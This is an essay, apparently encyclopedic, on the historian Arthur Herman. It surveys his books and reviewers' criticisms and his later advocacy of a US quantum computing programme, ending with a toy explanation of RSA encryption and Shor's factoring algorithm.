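# Arthur Herman: from historian of Western ideas to advocate of American leadership in quantum computing and AI

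## Herman's career and his early work on the idea of decline

Arthur Herman (born 1956) is an American historian and the author of eleven books, most of them histories for general readers. Since about 2017 he has also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Researchers in quantum computing are trying to build machines that compute with quantum states and could one day break much of today's encryption.

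Herman's degrees are in history, and he came to quantum computing and AI through defence. In 2012 he published a book on American industry in the Second World War, and from 2014 he worked at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute's event listings show that he spoke there about naval warfare, Japanese defence technology and shale gas in 2015 and 2016. In December 2017 he spoke about cybersecurity, which quantum computers could threaten by breaking codes. He spoke about quantum technology and patents in September 2018, and about AI and quantum technology together in April 2019.

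### Career

Herman grew up in Wisconsin. His father, also called Arthur L. Herman, was a Sanskrit scholar who taught philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point, which explains why some biographical entries mistakenly describe the son, a historian, as a philosophy professor. In an interview for C-SPAN's *Joseph McCarthy* (2000), Herman said he received a BA from the University of Minnesota in 1978, then a master's in 1980 and a doctorate in 1985, both from Johns Hopkins. His dissertation, dated 1984, examines the assembly that the Huguenots, the Protestants of France, held at Saumur in 1611, and what their conduct there revealed about their political beliefs.

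Herman began as a specialist historian. SNAC's *Herman, Arthur, 1956-*, an entry in a catalogue of archival collections, lists contributions to the *Journal of Modern History* and the *Sixteenth Century Journal*, and work as a consulting editor for Time-Life Books. He taught at Sewanee, Georgetown, the Catholic University of America and George Mason University, mostly in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Around 1990 he also started lecturing at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, where he organised the Western Heritage Program, a series of public courses. He was still doing this in February 2000, when he described himself to C-SPAN as a visiting associate professor at George Mason.

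Herman's bestseller on the Scots followed in 2001, and from 2007 to 2009 he sat on the Scottish Arts Council as its first member who was not a British citizen. He then had a post at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, though the evidence for it is thin. Porchlight Books' *About Arthur Herman* calls him a visiting scholar there. The undated note mentions a 2009 prize nomination and treats his 2008 book as his latest, so it was written before his next book came out in 2012.

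Herman joined the Hudson Institute in 2014, according to his profile at the consulting firm American Global Strategies, and was speaking at its events by that December. Hudson, his base for the following decade, is a conservative think tank that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and two colleagues founded in 1961. It works mainly on defence and foreign policy, and is funded by individuals, foundations, companies and governments. Herman later founded and directed its Quantum Alliance Initiative, a programme on quantum technology and policy. He also did government work during this period. *Dr. Arthur Herman*, a speaker's biography from the defence software company Govini, dates his service as senior adviser to Robert O'Brien, President Trump's National Security Advisor, to 2020–21, and his work on defence budget reform to 2022–24.

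Herman left the Hudson Institute in 2025. Its website still listed him as a senior fellow in April, but as a former one by December. He is a senior research fellow at the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas at Austin, where he has published since December 2024. Civitas's profile of him, *Arthur Herman*, still gives his old Hudson title. He also runs a technology consulting company, Freedom's Forge Solutions.

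Hudson and Civitas both credit him with nine books, a count that the same neglect has left out of date since 2021. He published a tenth that year, a history of the Scandinavians, and an eleventh in April 2026, *Founder's Fire*, about the founders of American institutions and companies. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Founder’s Fire* (2026) gives the total as eleven.

### *The Idea of Decline in Western History*

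Herman's first book, published in March 1997, is about declinism, the belief that a civilization, in this case the West, is in lasting and perhaps unavoidable decline. In *The Appeal of Decline*, a warm review of the book, the political theorist Kenneth Minogue (1997) traced the belief to an old theory of cycles. Virtue makes a people strong, strength brings dominion and then riches, and riches bring luxury, which ends in weakness and collapse. Nineteenth-century Europeans knew that Rome had followed this pattern, and they wondered whether modern Europe, richer and more powerful than any earlier civilization, could escape it.

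Many of the thinkers in Herman's story answered that it could not, for very different reasons. Arthur de Gobineau, a French writer on race, held that all civilization came from an original Aryan people whose blood was now being diluted through mixing. He even credited Chinese civilization to Aryan warriors from India. The Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt saw the danger in democracy, which let the masses vulgarize an inherited culture while the bureaucracy grew. His colleague at Basel, Friedrich Nietzsche, thought that Europe had gone wrong as early as Socrates. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, looked for signs of degeneration in the bodies of criminals. Others then used his science to brand the Jews as degenerate, and Lombroso, who was Jewish, replied that anti-Semitism was itself a symptom of degeneration.

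Minogue found that declinists all divide the world into vitality and routine, and see decline as vitality hardening into routine. German writers before the First World War called these *Kultur*, the source of life, and *Zivilisation*, the mechanical cleverness of commerce and technology. Any group can be assigned to either side. W. E. B. Du Bois, the black American sociologist, encountered the German version as a student and reversed Gobineau's view, so that Africans had the vitality and the white world was artificial. Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* made the mood widespread after 1918. The Frankfurt School, a circle of German Marxists who fled to America from the Nazis, found the same lifelessness in consumer goods and mass entertainment.

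According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Idea of Decline in Western History*, some of the writers Herman surveyed, such as the British historian Arnold Toynbee, watched the West's collapse coming with dread, while others, including Gore Vidal and Christopher Lasch, took a grim satisfaction in it.

Herman argues partly from the historical record against intellectuals who announced the collapse of the West. They had been doing so for more than 150 years, he wrote, while the West's influence grew faster than ever before. Fareed Zakaria quoted this central claim in his *New York Times* review of the book, and Herman's literary agency, Writers' Representatives, reprints the passage in *The Idea of Decline in Western History*. Zakaria noted that the criticism applies to both left and right. Herman places Al Gore's fears for the environment and the conservative judge Robert Bork's fears for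 American morals in what he considers one long, mistaken tradition.

Herman's point about the growth of Western influence is a good answer to anyone who predicted that Western power would soon fail. It is a weaker answer to Burckhardt or the Frankfurt School, who could accept it and reply that the spread of commerce and machinery was what they objected to. Publishers Weekly remarked that Herman sidesteps the question of whether the West is declining, since he sets out only to trace the idea. The history of an idea cannot settle whether it is true this time. An essay from the free-market institute AIER later used the book to dismiss both racist alarm about immigration and concern about climate change as the same old prophecy. But climate forecasts have to be tested against measurements of the climate, and Spengler's errors have no bearing on them.

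The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb admired the book but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. She wrote in the *Washington Post* that prophecies of decline do not cause decline. She saw the evidence of decline in a civilization's loss of confidence in the ideas that sustain it, and she thought Herman had documented that loss very persuasively. She therefore took his five hundred pages of eminent Westerners despairing of the West as a reason to worry.

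### *Joseph McCarthy*

Herman's second book, *Joseph McCarthy*, published at the end of 1999, took him from the history of ideas into American politics. In February 1950 McCarthy, an obscure Republican senator from Wisconsin, charged that Communists were working in the State Department. Nearly five years of investigations followed before the Senate censured him in December 1954, and his name has stood for reckless accusation ever since. The book is a revisionist attempt to overturn that settled judgement, which Herman had once shared. He told C-SPAN that he grew up a progressive and belonged to the left in graduate school, where he was greatly impressed by Victor Navasky's *Naming Names*, a sympathetic account of people caught up in the accusations. Events in Vietnam and Cambodia after the American withdrawal disillusioned him, and he moved slowly to the right.

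Robert Novak, a conservative columnist who welcomed the book in the Washington Examiner's *McCarthy's Historian*, called it a vindication of McCarthyism, if not of McCarthy. Herman concedes that the senator lied, exaggerated his lists of suspects and knew remarkably little about communism, but argues that he was right on the larger question of how to fight the Cold War. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the other eminent men around President Truman treated the Soviet Union as a conventional power. In Herman's view, McCarthy and his allies understood that this was the way to lose. His argument does not require the officials to have been traitors. He portrays Philip Jessup, an ambassador whom McCarthy attacked, as a "well-meaning dupe" whose advice still served Communist interests.

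The new evidence came from Venona, the American project that decoded Soviet intelligence cables. The government released the results in 1995, and they showed that Soviet espionage in wartime Washington had been real and had reached high levels of government. On C-SPAN, Herman gave the example of Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt.

He also reexamined the dispute over McCarthy's first speech, at Wheeling, West Virginia. Witnesses remembered McCarthy claiming that there were 205 Communists in the State Department; McCarthy later denied this under oath and insisted he had said 57. According to Herman, a House committee had reviewed State Department personnel files and listed employees it found suspect, some as party members and others for their associations. In 1948 the department replied that 57 of them were still employed there, with their cases pending. In Herman's reconstruction,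 McCarthy's speechwriter typed 205 into the draft as a placeholder, someone later corrected it to 57, and McCarthy, who rarely kept to a script, probably read out the wrong figure. No recording survives to test this, and Herman himself called the documentary support "flimsy". If Herman is right, McCarthy did not invent a number, but he did present a two-year-old count of unresolved cases as a count of Communists and their sympathizers still in office.

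David Greenberg, then a fellow in American history at Columbia, called the book "a model of muddy thinking" in a passage that the C-SPAN interviewer read to Herman. He objected to Herman's inference from Venona that because some officials had spied, McCarthy's campaign did good. The dates support Greenberg's criticism. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books about another history of the period, the newly opened archives showed a limited conspiracy that had mostly stopped working after 1945, five years before McCarthy's Wheeling speech. The same essay treats the guilt of Alger Hiss, the most famous of the accused, as established. In The Irish Times' *Senator Joseph McCarthy*, Brendan Barrington added that McCarthy had no part in exposing any of the serious spies. Herman came close to granting this on C-SPAN, where he said that the people McCarthy pointed at "were not Alger Hisses".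 That leaves the charge that Acheson and his colleagues showed bad judgement, which decoded cables cannot prove or disprove.

The angriest replies to Herman's *Joseph McCarthy* (2000) concerned its treatment of General George Marshall, who was Truman's secretary of state and later of defence. McCarthy had told the Senate in 1951 that if Marshall were merely stupid, the laws of probability would have made some of his decisions favour the United States. Herman rejects the idea that Marshall wanted a Communist China, but says that McCarthy "in his own unreasonable way had raised a reasonable issue". He also protests that McCarthy never called Marshall a traitor. Salon's reviewer asked whether Herman was being incredibly literal or just naive, since McCarthy's remark implied that Marshall's errors were deliberate.

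Larry Bland (2000), in *McCarthy and His Enemies, Revisited*, was harsher still. Bland directed the project to publish Marshall's papers, so he had both expertise and a stake in the matter. He called the book a political tract and listed its devices: admitting a fault and explaining it away, saying that the liberals did it first, and saying that Stalin did worse. Much of this is mockery, but he also complained, more seriously, that Herman ignored half a century of diplomatic history, for instance when he repeated the claim that Marshall lost China by cutting off arms to the Nationalists in 1946.

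Barrington also objected that Herman left out the blacklists and loyalty boards, which reached far beyond the senator's own hearings. The New York Review essay describes the case of Lawrence Parker, a black ship's waiter who was barred from the waterfront in 1951 along with nearly three thousand other seamen and dockers. He was not accused of any particular act, only of belonging to a Communist-dominated union, which he had joined because it did not discriminate against black workers. A federal court did not overturn his dismissal until 1955. Anyone who defends McCarthyism as a cause has to weigh the harm to people like Parker against the threat from spies.

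Some reviews were kinder. Publishers Weekly judged *Joseph McCarthy* "generally fair" and thought that no one had placed McCarthy better among his friends and enemies. Kirkus Reviews found the book well researched but hectoring. Reviewers disagreed about the research. Salon called it exhaustive, while Bland observed that most of the sources were secondary, though they also included some hearings, interviews and manuscript collections. Herman's working papers for this book and for *The Idea of Decline* are now at George Mason University.

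Herman replied that his critics did not know how to classify a book that took neither side. He told C-SPAN that they assumed he was for McCarthy because he was not against him. Few readers have accepted that the book is neutral. *In McCarthyism’s Long Shadow*, a later survey of the biographies in Law & Liberty, called it "admiring but occasionally critical". The historian David Oshinsky, who also wrote a biography of McCarthy, listed Herman's book among several defences of McCarthy that had stirred little interest among conservatives.

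Herman maintained his position when he reviewed *Demagogue*, a new biography of Senator Joseph McCarthy by the journalist Larry Tye, for the *Claremont Review of Books*. In the review, titled *The Redhunter*, he complained that Tye had rehashed the verdicts of earlier detractors and neglected the FBI records. He argued that the real work of history is understanding why people acted as they did, which is harder than praising or blaming them.

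## How his popular histories explain change through people and ideas

After *Joseph McCarthy*, Herman turned to popular history, which is written for general readers and usually relies on published scholarship and a strong narrative. He published eight such books between 2001 and 2021. In most of them, a few people change the course of events by acting on strongly held ideas. According to one online encyclopedia entry, which cites no source, he generally follows the "great man" theory, the nineteenth-century view that world history is essentially the story of what exceptional individuals did.

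That label covers two different claims. The first is that individuals matter, so that events would have gone differently without a particular preacher or prime minister. Few historians would deny this. The second is that individuals matter more than institutions, economies or chance. A biography full of decisive acts supports only the first claim. To support the second, a historian has to compare cases and show, for example, that two countries with similar churches, laws and trade went different ways because only one of them had the right leader. Likewise, an idea can influence an event without being its main cause.

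### *How the Scots Invented the Modern World*

Herman's 2001 bestseller grew out of a course he taught at the Smithsonian on intellectual life in eighteenth-century Edinburgh. He argues that Scots of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries worked out the basic ideas of modern life, and that emigrants carried them to America and the British Empire. According to the Scottish columnist Ian Ritchie in *Litany of Scots' achievements makes for enlightening read* (2002), Herman allows that the English, French, Germans and others supplied the bricks and mortar of the modern world, but credits the Scots with the blueprints.

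Penguin Random House puts sales at more than 350,000 copies worldwide. A later publisher's blurb for his 2013 book *The Cave and the Light*, still on Goodreads, gives half a million.

The bookseller Biblio's page for *How the Scots Invented the Modern World* reproduces the chapter on the Scottish Reformation, in which Herman comes closest to great-man history. He calls the Reformation "the achievement of one man of heroic will and tireless energy", the preacher John Knox, who from 1559 "single-handedly" bullied the nobles and townspeople into overthrowing the Catholic Church. But he also mentions that Knox's closest allies were nobles who had their own interest in weakening the monarchy.

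As the chapter goes on, Herman turns from Knox to the church he founded and the mass movement that followed. Congregations of the Kirk, the Presbyterian Church of Scotland, elected their elders, who sent deputies to local synods and through them to a General Assembly. In 1638, long after Knox's death, thousands of people signed the National Covenant against Charles I's interference in their worship. In a passage that TeleRead quotes, Herman states his thesis in similar terms, calling the Scottish outlook a deliberate creation "conceived by many minds and carried out by many hands".

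Herman's argument about schooling shows how he connects an institution to the modern world. It starts in 1696, when the authorities in Edinburgh arrested a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy and hanged him a few months later. Also in 1696, the Scottish Parliament passed an Act for Setting Schools, which required a school in every parish that lacked one. Thingfinder's blog post *Scotland became Europe's first modern literate society* (2016) quotes Herman's account of the act. In a second extract on Thingfinder, Herman moves on to the universities. Tuition at Glasgow cost five pounds, knowing Latin was usually enough for admission, and many boys learned it at the parish school. Student numbers trebled between 1720 and 1840.

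These universities trained and employed the philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment. Thomas Reid of Aberdeen founded the philosophy of common sense, which held that ordinary people grasp certain basic truths without proof. In a passage that Alexander Craig quoted in *The Importance of Being Scottish*, Herman says that Thomas Jefferson "very probably" took the "self-evident truths" of the Declaration of Independence from Reid.

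Each step is plausible, but several are weaker than they look. According to the National Library of Scotland's *Rise of literacy*, Knox had called for a school in every parish in 1560, and the authorities had tried to establish them by acts of 1616 and 1633. Even after the act of 1696, many parents could not afford the fees. The growth in student numbers is also less striking because the population more than doubled over the same period. A Scottish teacher, William Small, did educate Jefferson in Virginia, but John Locke, an Englishman, had written about self-evident truths in 1690. Jefferson's draft first read "sacred and undeniable", and some historians credit Benjamin Franklin with changing it to "self-evident".

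Herman also gives the Enlightenment other causes, several of them economic or political. The treaty of 1707 that united Scotland with England opened England's overseas markets to Scottish merchants. Herman writes that Scotland's political class was committing suicide by signing it, but that the treaty then "launched an economic boom". He also mentions the post coach, which put Edinburgh and Glasgow half a day apart and let Adam Smith and his friends exchange ideas. Jane Shaw, who listed these causes in History News Network's *The Cause of the Scottish Enlightenment* (2009), complained that Herman never quite pulls them together. Her complaint bears on the great-man label because Herman includes institutions and trade but does not weigh them against Knox or Smith, so a reader cannot tell how much of the result he credits to each.

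The claim about blueprints is easiest to test on political ideas. In 1579 George Buchanan, a scholar and ally of Knox, published a book arguing that the people confer power on their rulers and may take it back. Herman calls this the first full doctrine of popular sovereignty in Europe and "a vision of politics unlike any other at the time", but French Protestants had been making similar arguments since the St Bartholomew's Day massacre earlier that decade. Their most famous tract, the *Vindiciae contra tyrannos*, appeared the same year as Buchanan's book. In 1581 the Dutch States General renounced Philip II of Spain, arguing that a prince exists for the sake of his subjects. Herman can still make a case for Buchanan, who had drafted his book some years earlier and went further than the French. Buchanan allowed any citizen to kill a tyrant, whereas the French tract generally left resistance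 to magistrates. But Herman is wrong to present Scotland as thinking alone, and he was well placed to know it, since he had written his dissertation on the politics of the French Protestants.

Herman's argument is harder to support for commerce and industry. Amsterdam had a public exchange bank and a market in company shares in the early 1600s, and Smith described the bank at length in *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith spent much of 1766 in Paris among French economists who were already arguing for free trade in grain. James Watt's steam engine improved on one that the Englishman Thomas Newcomen had built by 1712. All of these were designs that others copied, so they count as blueprints in Herman's sense.

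The Scots of the time did not see themselves as sole inventors. Pye (2023), in *The Scottish Enlightenment and the Remaking of Modern History*, argues that after the Jacobite rebellion of 1745, which contemporaries blamed on Scotland's feudal institutions, Scottish jurists and historians began to ask what it meant to become modern. They refused to treat England as the model and studied its history as part of Europe's wider emergence from feudalism.

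Most reviewers liked *How the Scots Invented the Modern World* but rejected the claim in its title. In a 2005 review with the same title, The Presbyterian Outlook's reviewer thought that Herman "remarkably succeeds", partly by ignoring somewhat parallel developments elsewhere in Europe. The biographer Adam Sisman wrote in the *Washington Post* that Herman did not know when to stop and wanted to make the Scots responsible for everything. The novelist Irvine Welsh objected that he played down the Scots' part in the slave trade and in the Highland Clearances, the mass evictions of Highland tenants. In *Flower Of Scotland*, the critic Allan Massie compared the book with James Buchan's study of Edinburgh, found Herman broader and Buchan deeper, and advised people to read Herman first.

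Ritchie also described a debate in Edinburgh where Scottish and English historians praised the book but found its claims too extreme. Someone suggested that a salesman at the publisher had taken over the American title, which includes the words "Our World and Everything in It". Herman replied that he had written the title himself and meant it ironically. The irony is hard to detect because he seriously makes the same claim about modern ideals in the book.

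### *Gandhi and Churchill*

*Gandhi and Churchill* (2008) is a paired biography. Herman follows the two men in parallel from their births, five years apart, through London, South Africa and India, where both spent time. Both served in the Boer War, Gandhi with an ambulance corps and Churchill as a reporter who sometimes fought. The Publishers Weekly review *Gandhi & Churchill* noted that the two began their careers with remarkably similar views and shared an obsession with physical courage. The format lets Herman show how two products of the late Victorian empire came to opposite conclusions about it.

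Herman looks for the origins of his subjects' convictions in their family and upbringing. In the first chapter of *Gandhi & Churchill*, he describes how Churchill's father, Lord Randolph, took up one issue after another to get attention before settling on India. Lord Randolph toured the country in the winter of 1884–85 and became secretary of state for India at thirty-six. Herman connects the son's politics to a belief that had developed among the British in India that they ruled it for the Indians' good as well as their own.

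In Herman's account, Churchill and Gandhi both misjudged India. Churchill thought that Indians could not govern themselves and that Britain could and should keep them in the empire, long after most British politicians had stopped thinking so. Gandhi imagined an India of peaceful villages and expected to win independence without violence. He lived to see Partition, the division of the country into India and Pakistan in 1947, and the massacres that came with it.

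Herman therefore ends with a conclusion at odds with the belief that great men shape history. "The world refused to be reshaped in either Churchill's or Gandhi's image," he writes, and "History stayed on its steady oblivious course." Samanth Subramanian, in The National's *Skipped by history*, contrasted these lines with Thomas Carlyle's dictum that "the history of the world is but the biography of great men" and thought Herman had gone too far in the other direction.

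One of Herman's examples is the protests of 1945, when the British publicly tried Indian soldiers who had fought for independence. Herman says this movement, which Gandhi did not start, did the most lasting damage to British rule. Subramanian answered with the salt campaign of 1930, in which Gandhi asked Indians to defy the salt tax and submit peacefully to arrest. The police arrested 90,000 people, and the next year the viceroy signed a pact with Gandhi, the first official sign that the two sides were equals. Both men may be right, since the salt campaign changed how Indians and Britons regarded each other, while the trials threatened the loyalty of the army, without which Britain could not hold India. But if the army was decisive, the end of the empire owed less to either of Herman's subjects than his subtitle, *The Epic Rivalry That Destroyed an Empire and Forged Our Age*, suggests.

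Subramanian also disputed the rivalry between Gandhi and Churchill. They met only once, in London in November 1906, when Gandhi came to protest against the treatment of Indians in South Africa and Churchill was a junior minister at the Colonial Office. They seldom wrote to each other, and each often fought harder against his own countrymen than against the other. Gandhi had to contend with Mohammad Ali Jinnah, who demanded a Muslim state, and with B. R. Ambedkar, who spoke for the untouchables. Subramanian most admired the chapters on these domestic struggles. He liked the treatment of the two careers less, because Herman gives half a chapter to Churchill's failure at Gallipoli and barely mentions Dunkirk or the Battle of Britain.

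*Arthur Herman. Gandhi and Churchill* (2009), a review on the pacifist site Peace Theology, argues that Herman contradicts himself by portraying Gandhi as both wholly ineffective and hugely influential. It adds that Herman never properly explains satyagraha, Gandhi's method of nonviolent resistance. Much of the portrait would be consistent if Gandhi failed in his own aims but still had enormous effects. His power would then lie in a method that others could take up, so leaving that method unexplained is a serious gap.

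The book nonetheless became a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2009. The judges, whom Writers' Representatives quote in *Gandhi & Churchill*, praised its "extraordinary balance" and called it deeply researched. But Ernest Lefever, a conservative foreign-policy writer who had marched for Gandhi's release as a student, pointed out in The Washington Times (2008) that nearly all the notes cite books, newspapers and journals, with few archives or interviews. He judged the book first-class journalism, not scholarship, and noted that Herman does not say which of the two men did more to decide India's fate.

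### *The Cave and the Light*

In *The Cave and the Light* (2013), Herman's focus shifts from individuals to ideas. The title comes from Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows on the wall for the real world. In *5 Reasons Why Plato and Aristotle Still Matter Today*, Herman writes that Plato saw the visible world as a small part of a higher reality, which we reach through contemplation, while Aristotle thought knowledge begins with facts, which we find by observing the world around us. Herman makes Plato the spokesman for mystics, poets and reformers, and Aristotle the father of science and technology. He claims that the entire history of Western civilization has been the struggle between these two ways of seeing the world.

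The poles also differ politically. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, while Aristotle, as Brian Anderson explained in his admiring review *The West's Dynamic Tension*, wanted citizens to take turns ruling and being ruled. Herman thinks the West needs both sides because the tension between them has kept it inventive. He describes himself as a Platonist and "secret Aristotle wannabe", although reviewers generally took him for an Aristotelian.

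Augustine, the fifth-century bishop and theologian, fits easily near Plato's end of the scale. He had read Plato's later followers, and he taught that the earthly city passes away while the city of God endures. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, is much harder to place. He held that ideas are tools and that people should judge them by the results of acting on them. This view of knowledge puts him close to Herman's Aristotle, who asks how things work. Yet Herman counts him among Plato's "American offspring", along with Presidents Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt. This grouping suggests that Herman sorted Dewey by his politics, as a man who trusted experts and government to improve society. A single line between Plato and Aristotle cannot place a thinker who is close to one on knowledge and to the other on government.

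The essayist David Rieff made the general objection to the book in *Western Civilization's Life Coach*, a savage review in The National Interest. He granted that it might give a bright high-school student a first framework, but thought it absurd to explain every major political event in the West by Plato and Aristotle. He faulted even the treatment of Augustine, because Herman puts Plato at the centre of early Christian thought and says little about Judaism. Augustine had to reconcile Greek philosophy with a faith that began among Jews. Rieff thought this was the important tension, and that Aristotle had little to do with it.

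Rieff also noted that Herman concedes, at the end of the book, that one could call the struggle "yin and yang or right brain versus left brain". If so, the contrast might be found in any society and cannot explain what was special about the West. (In his article on the two philosophers, Herman told readers to forget the two halves of the brain, since neuroscience had debunked the theory.) Another difficulty is that it is hard to imagine a thinker who would not fit the scheme, since Herman can attribute a thinker's ideas to Plato, to Aristotle, to a blend of the two or to the tension between them.

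In *The Cave and the Light*, Herman also explicitly makes the ambitious claim that ideas cause historical change. He writes that historians today explain the spread of Christianity through the Roman Empire by social and economic factors, but he thinks the religion succeeded above all by "seizing the high ground of Greek thought". To defend this, he would have to show that Christianity spread fastest where people knew Greek philosophy, or that it won over the educated first and everyone else through them. Rieff complained that the book leaves out climate, agriculture and migration. Other reviewers minded less. The Kirkus reviewer wrote that Herman "whips his thesis for all it's worth—which is considerable".

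### The "great man" label and the other histories

Rieff described Herman better than the usual label does, calling him a "serial extoller" who seizes on a great man, a great people or a great institution and presents it as the key to the West's success. Herman's remaining histories fit this description. In *To Rule the Waves* (2004) the hero is an institution, the Royal Navy, which Herman credits with shaping the modern world. *Douglas MacArthur* (2016), a life of the American general who commanded in the Pacific and in Korea, best fits the great-man pattern. In *1917* (2017) Herman returns to the paired portrait and traces a century of ideological conflict to Lenin's and Woodrow Wilson's rival plans for remaking the world. *The Viking Heart* (2021) is about a people, the Scandinavians. Herman attributes their influence, from the Viking raids to the settlement of the American Midwest, largely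 to character and culture.

The great-man label fits some of these books but not others, least of all *Gandhi and Churchill*. When Craig applied the phrase "Great Men approach" to the book on the Scots, he meant more narrowly that Herman had written about success and individuals without analysing who emigrated, where and why. That fairly describes how Herman selects his material. He prefers writing about individuals with strong convictions to writing about large groups, and he usually tells the story of what those individuals did instead of arguing that nothing else mattered as much.

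## Freedom's Forge and the case for a national quantum programme

### *Freedom's Forge*

Herman moved from history into policy with *Freedom's Forge* (2012). Its heroes are the industrialists William Knudsen, a Danish immigrant who had risen from the factory floor to the presidency of General Motors, and Henry Kaiser, who had built dams but never a ship. Herman argues that once men like these had government contracts and the freedom to work out the details, they produced the weapons that won the Second World War.

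Herman retold the story in *The Private Sector Goes to War* (2026). In May 1940, as the Germans overran France, the United States had the world's nineteenth-largest army, smaller than Portugal's. President Roosevelt turned to Knudsen, who left General Motors to work for a dollar a year and warned that industry would need eighteen months to retool. Knudsen went to the companies with the best engineers, even for products they had never made. He persuaded the government to pay in advance and cover costs plus a fixed fee. Under the old rules, the Army had sent out 186 requests for proposals that summer and received two replies. He also insisted that the work stay voluntary, so that companies could choose what they made best. Rock-Ola, a jukebox maker, took a contract for rifles.

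The Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, is the best-known example of the results. The web history *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours* gives 150 days as the build time for the first one. In November 1942 one of Kaiser's yards in California assembled the *Robert E. Peary* in 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes. His workers built large sections separately and then welded them together, instead of building up each hull piece by piece. The five-day ship was a publicity feat that took special preparation, and an ordinary one still took weeks, though the British political strategist Dominic Cummings, in his notes on Herman's book, *People, ideas, machines X*, described the change as cutting production time from half a year to five days. The total of 2,710 Liberty ships built in American yards is more impressive than the record.

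Some of Herman's figures need checking. He wrote in 2026 that the United States was producing eight aircraft carriers a month by 1944. At that rate it would have built 141, his total for the whole war, in eighteen months.

Kaiser also had government help. Macmillan's textbook extract *Financing the War* credits his workers with nearly 1,500 ships of all kinds, and reports that a federal agency lent him $300 million to build shipyards and factories. The historian Mark Wilson made this public money central to *Destructive Creation* (2016). According to a review by Jaworski (2017), Wilson disputes the common assumption that leading industrialists were the architects of the wartime arsenal. The federal government paid for nearly three-quarters of the $26 billion in new capital investment during the war. Its Defense Plant Corporation financed factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to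 companies. The corporation's investments accounted for 96 per cent of the country's synthetic rubber and 71 per cent of its aircraft and aircraft engines, according to an essay in American Affairs.

Wilson thinks business leaders worked hard to hide the public contribution. Their trade association sent a "Production for Victory" tour around the country in 1942, and companies bought radio advertisements to praise free enterprise. The economist Thomas Duncan described this campaign in a review also titled *Destructive Creation* (2017). He admired Wilson's research but thought it did not settle the question. Large firms still dominated the main contracts, and General Motors and Du Pont found ways around the tax on excess profits.

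Herman and Wilson disagree mainly about who deserves the credit, and less about what happened. In *Book Review*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith fairly credited the government with deciding what to make, paying for it and securing the raw materials, and companies with designing the weapons and running the factories. He liked *Freedom's Forge* better than any other book he had read on the subject, but called it "too one-sided" for praising the industrialists and scoffing at Roosevelt's officials.

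Herman's claim that the work was voluntary is the hardest to defend. In January 1942 a government board ordered an end to civilian car production. The United States Studies Centre's *How America Renewed Itself*, an approving review of the book, calls this order a disaster because it put 400,000 car workers out of a job. The order also left the carmakers with little to produce except weapons, though they could choose which contracts to take.

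### The turn to quantum technology

In *NanoBCA Interview*, conducted for a nanotechnology trade group in 2019, Steve Waite asked Herman what had drawn him to quantum technology. Herman began his answer with *Freedom's Forge* and its success in business circles. He had taken a general lesson about government and industry from the book, and he found a new national contest to apply it to in quantum computing.

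Herman's public work on quantum computing began with a Hudson Institute conference, *The Coming Quantum Revolution*, on 17 October 2017. The speakers included Christopher Monroe, a physicist and the chief scientist of IonQ, a Maryland company that builds quantum computers. FedScoop's *Quantum computing is coming for your encryption, it’s a matter of when* reported that the participants came from universities, companies and government. Later that month, Herman called for "a new Manhattan Project" in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Computer That Could Rule the World*. He expanded the argument the next summer in a long essay for *American Affairs*, *Winning the Race in Quantum Computing*, and in a report with Idalia Friedson, *Quantum Computing*.

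Herman argues that quantum computers will break the encryption that protects most digital information, that China is spending far more on them than the United States, and that only a coordinated national effort, with help from allies, can keep America ahead.

### How a quantum computer could break encryption

Herman's main example is RSA, a system that protects bank transfers and online payments. It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is hard. Suppose a bank picks the primes 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and a second number, 3. To send the message 4, a customer raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because the bank knows the primes, it can calculate a secret number, 7, that reverses the process. It raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves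 a remainder of 4. Anyone who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could also calculate the 7. In practice, the product often has 600 digits or more, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor numbers of that size in a useful time.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers by finding the length of a repeating cycle. For 33, one such cycle comes from dividing the powers of 5 by 33 and keeping only the remainders, which run 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1 and then repeat. The cycle has ten numbers, and the fifth, halfway through, is 23. Its neighbours, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, and these are the prime factors of 33. For a 600-digit number the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could work out its length.

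Herman explains this power wrongly. In the *American Affairs* essay he writes that a quantum system can "look at every potential solution simultaneously", like someone reading every book in the Library of Congress at once. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, rejected this popular picture in his talk *Quantum Computing* (2024). A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all possible strings of 0s and 1s. But measuring them gives only one string, at random. Each string has an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex, and the amplitude determines how likely that string is to appear. The programmer has to arrange the calculation so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers reinforce each other. According to Aaronson, researchers know how to get a huge speedup this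 way for only a few practical problems.

Herman and Friedson make the same mistake when they write that 300 qubits could conduct more calculations than there are atoms in the universe. Fully describing 300 qubits does require more amplitudes than that, but measuring the qubits yields only 300 bits.

Factoring is one of the few problems that quantum computers could solve vastly faster, so Herman's warning about encryption still holds. His economic promises of enormous improvements in weather forecasting, genetic research and traffic planning are more doubtful. Aaronson sees a strong case for using quantum computers to simulate chemistry and materials, but for optimization and machine learning the usual gain is only a square root, so a search that takes an ordinary computer a million steps would take a quantum computer about a thousand. Current quantum computers are too slow and error-prone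 for that speedup to help.

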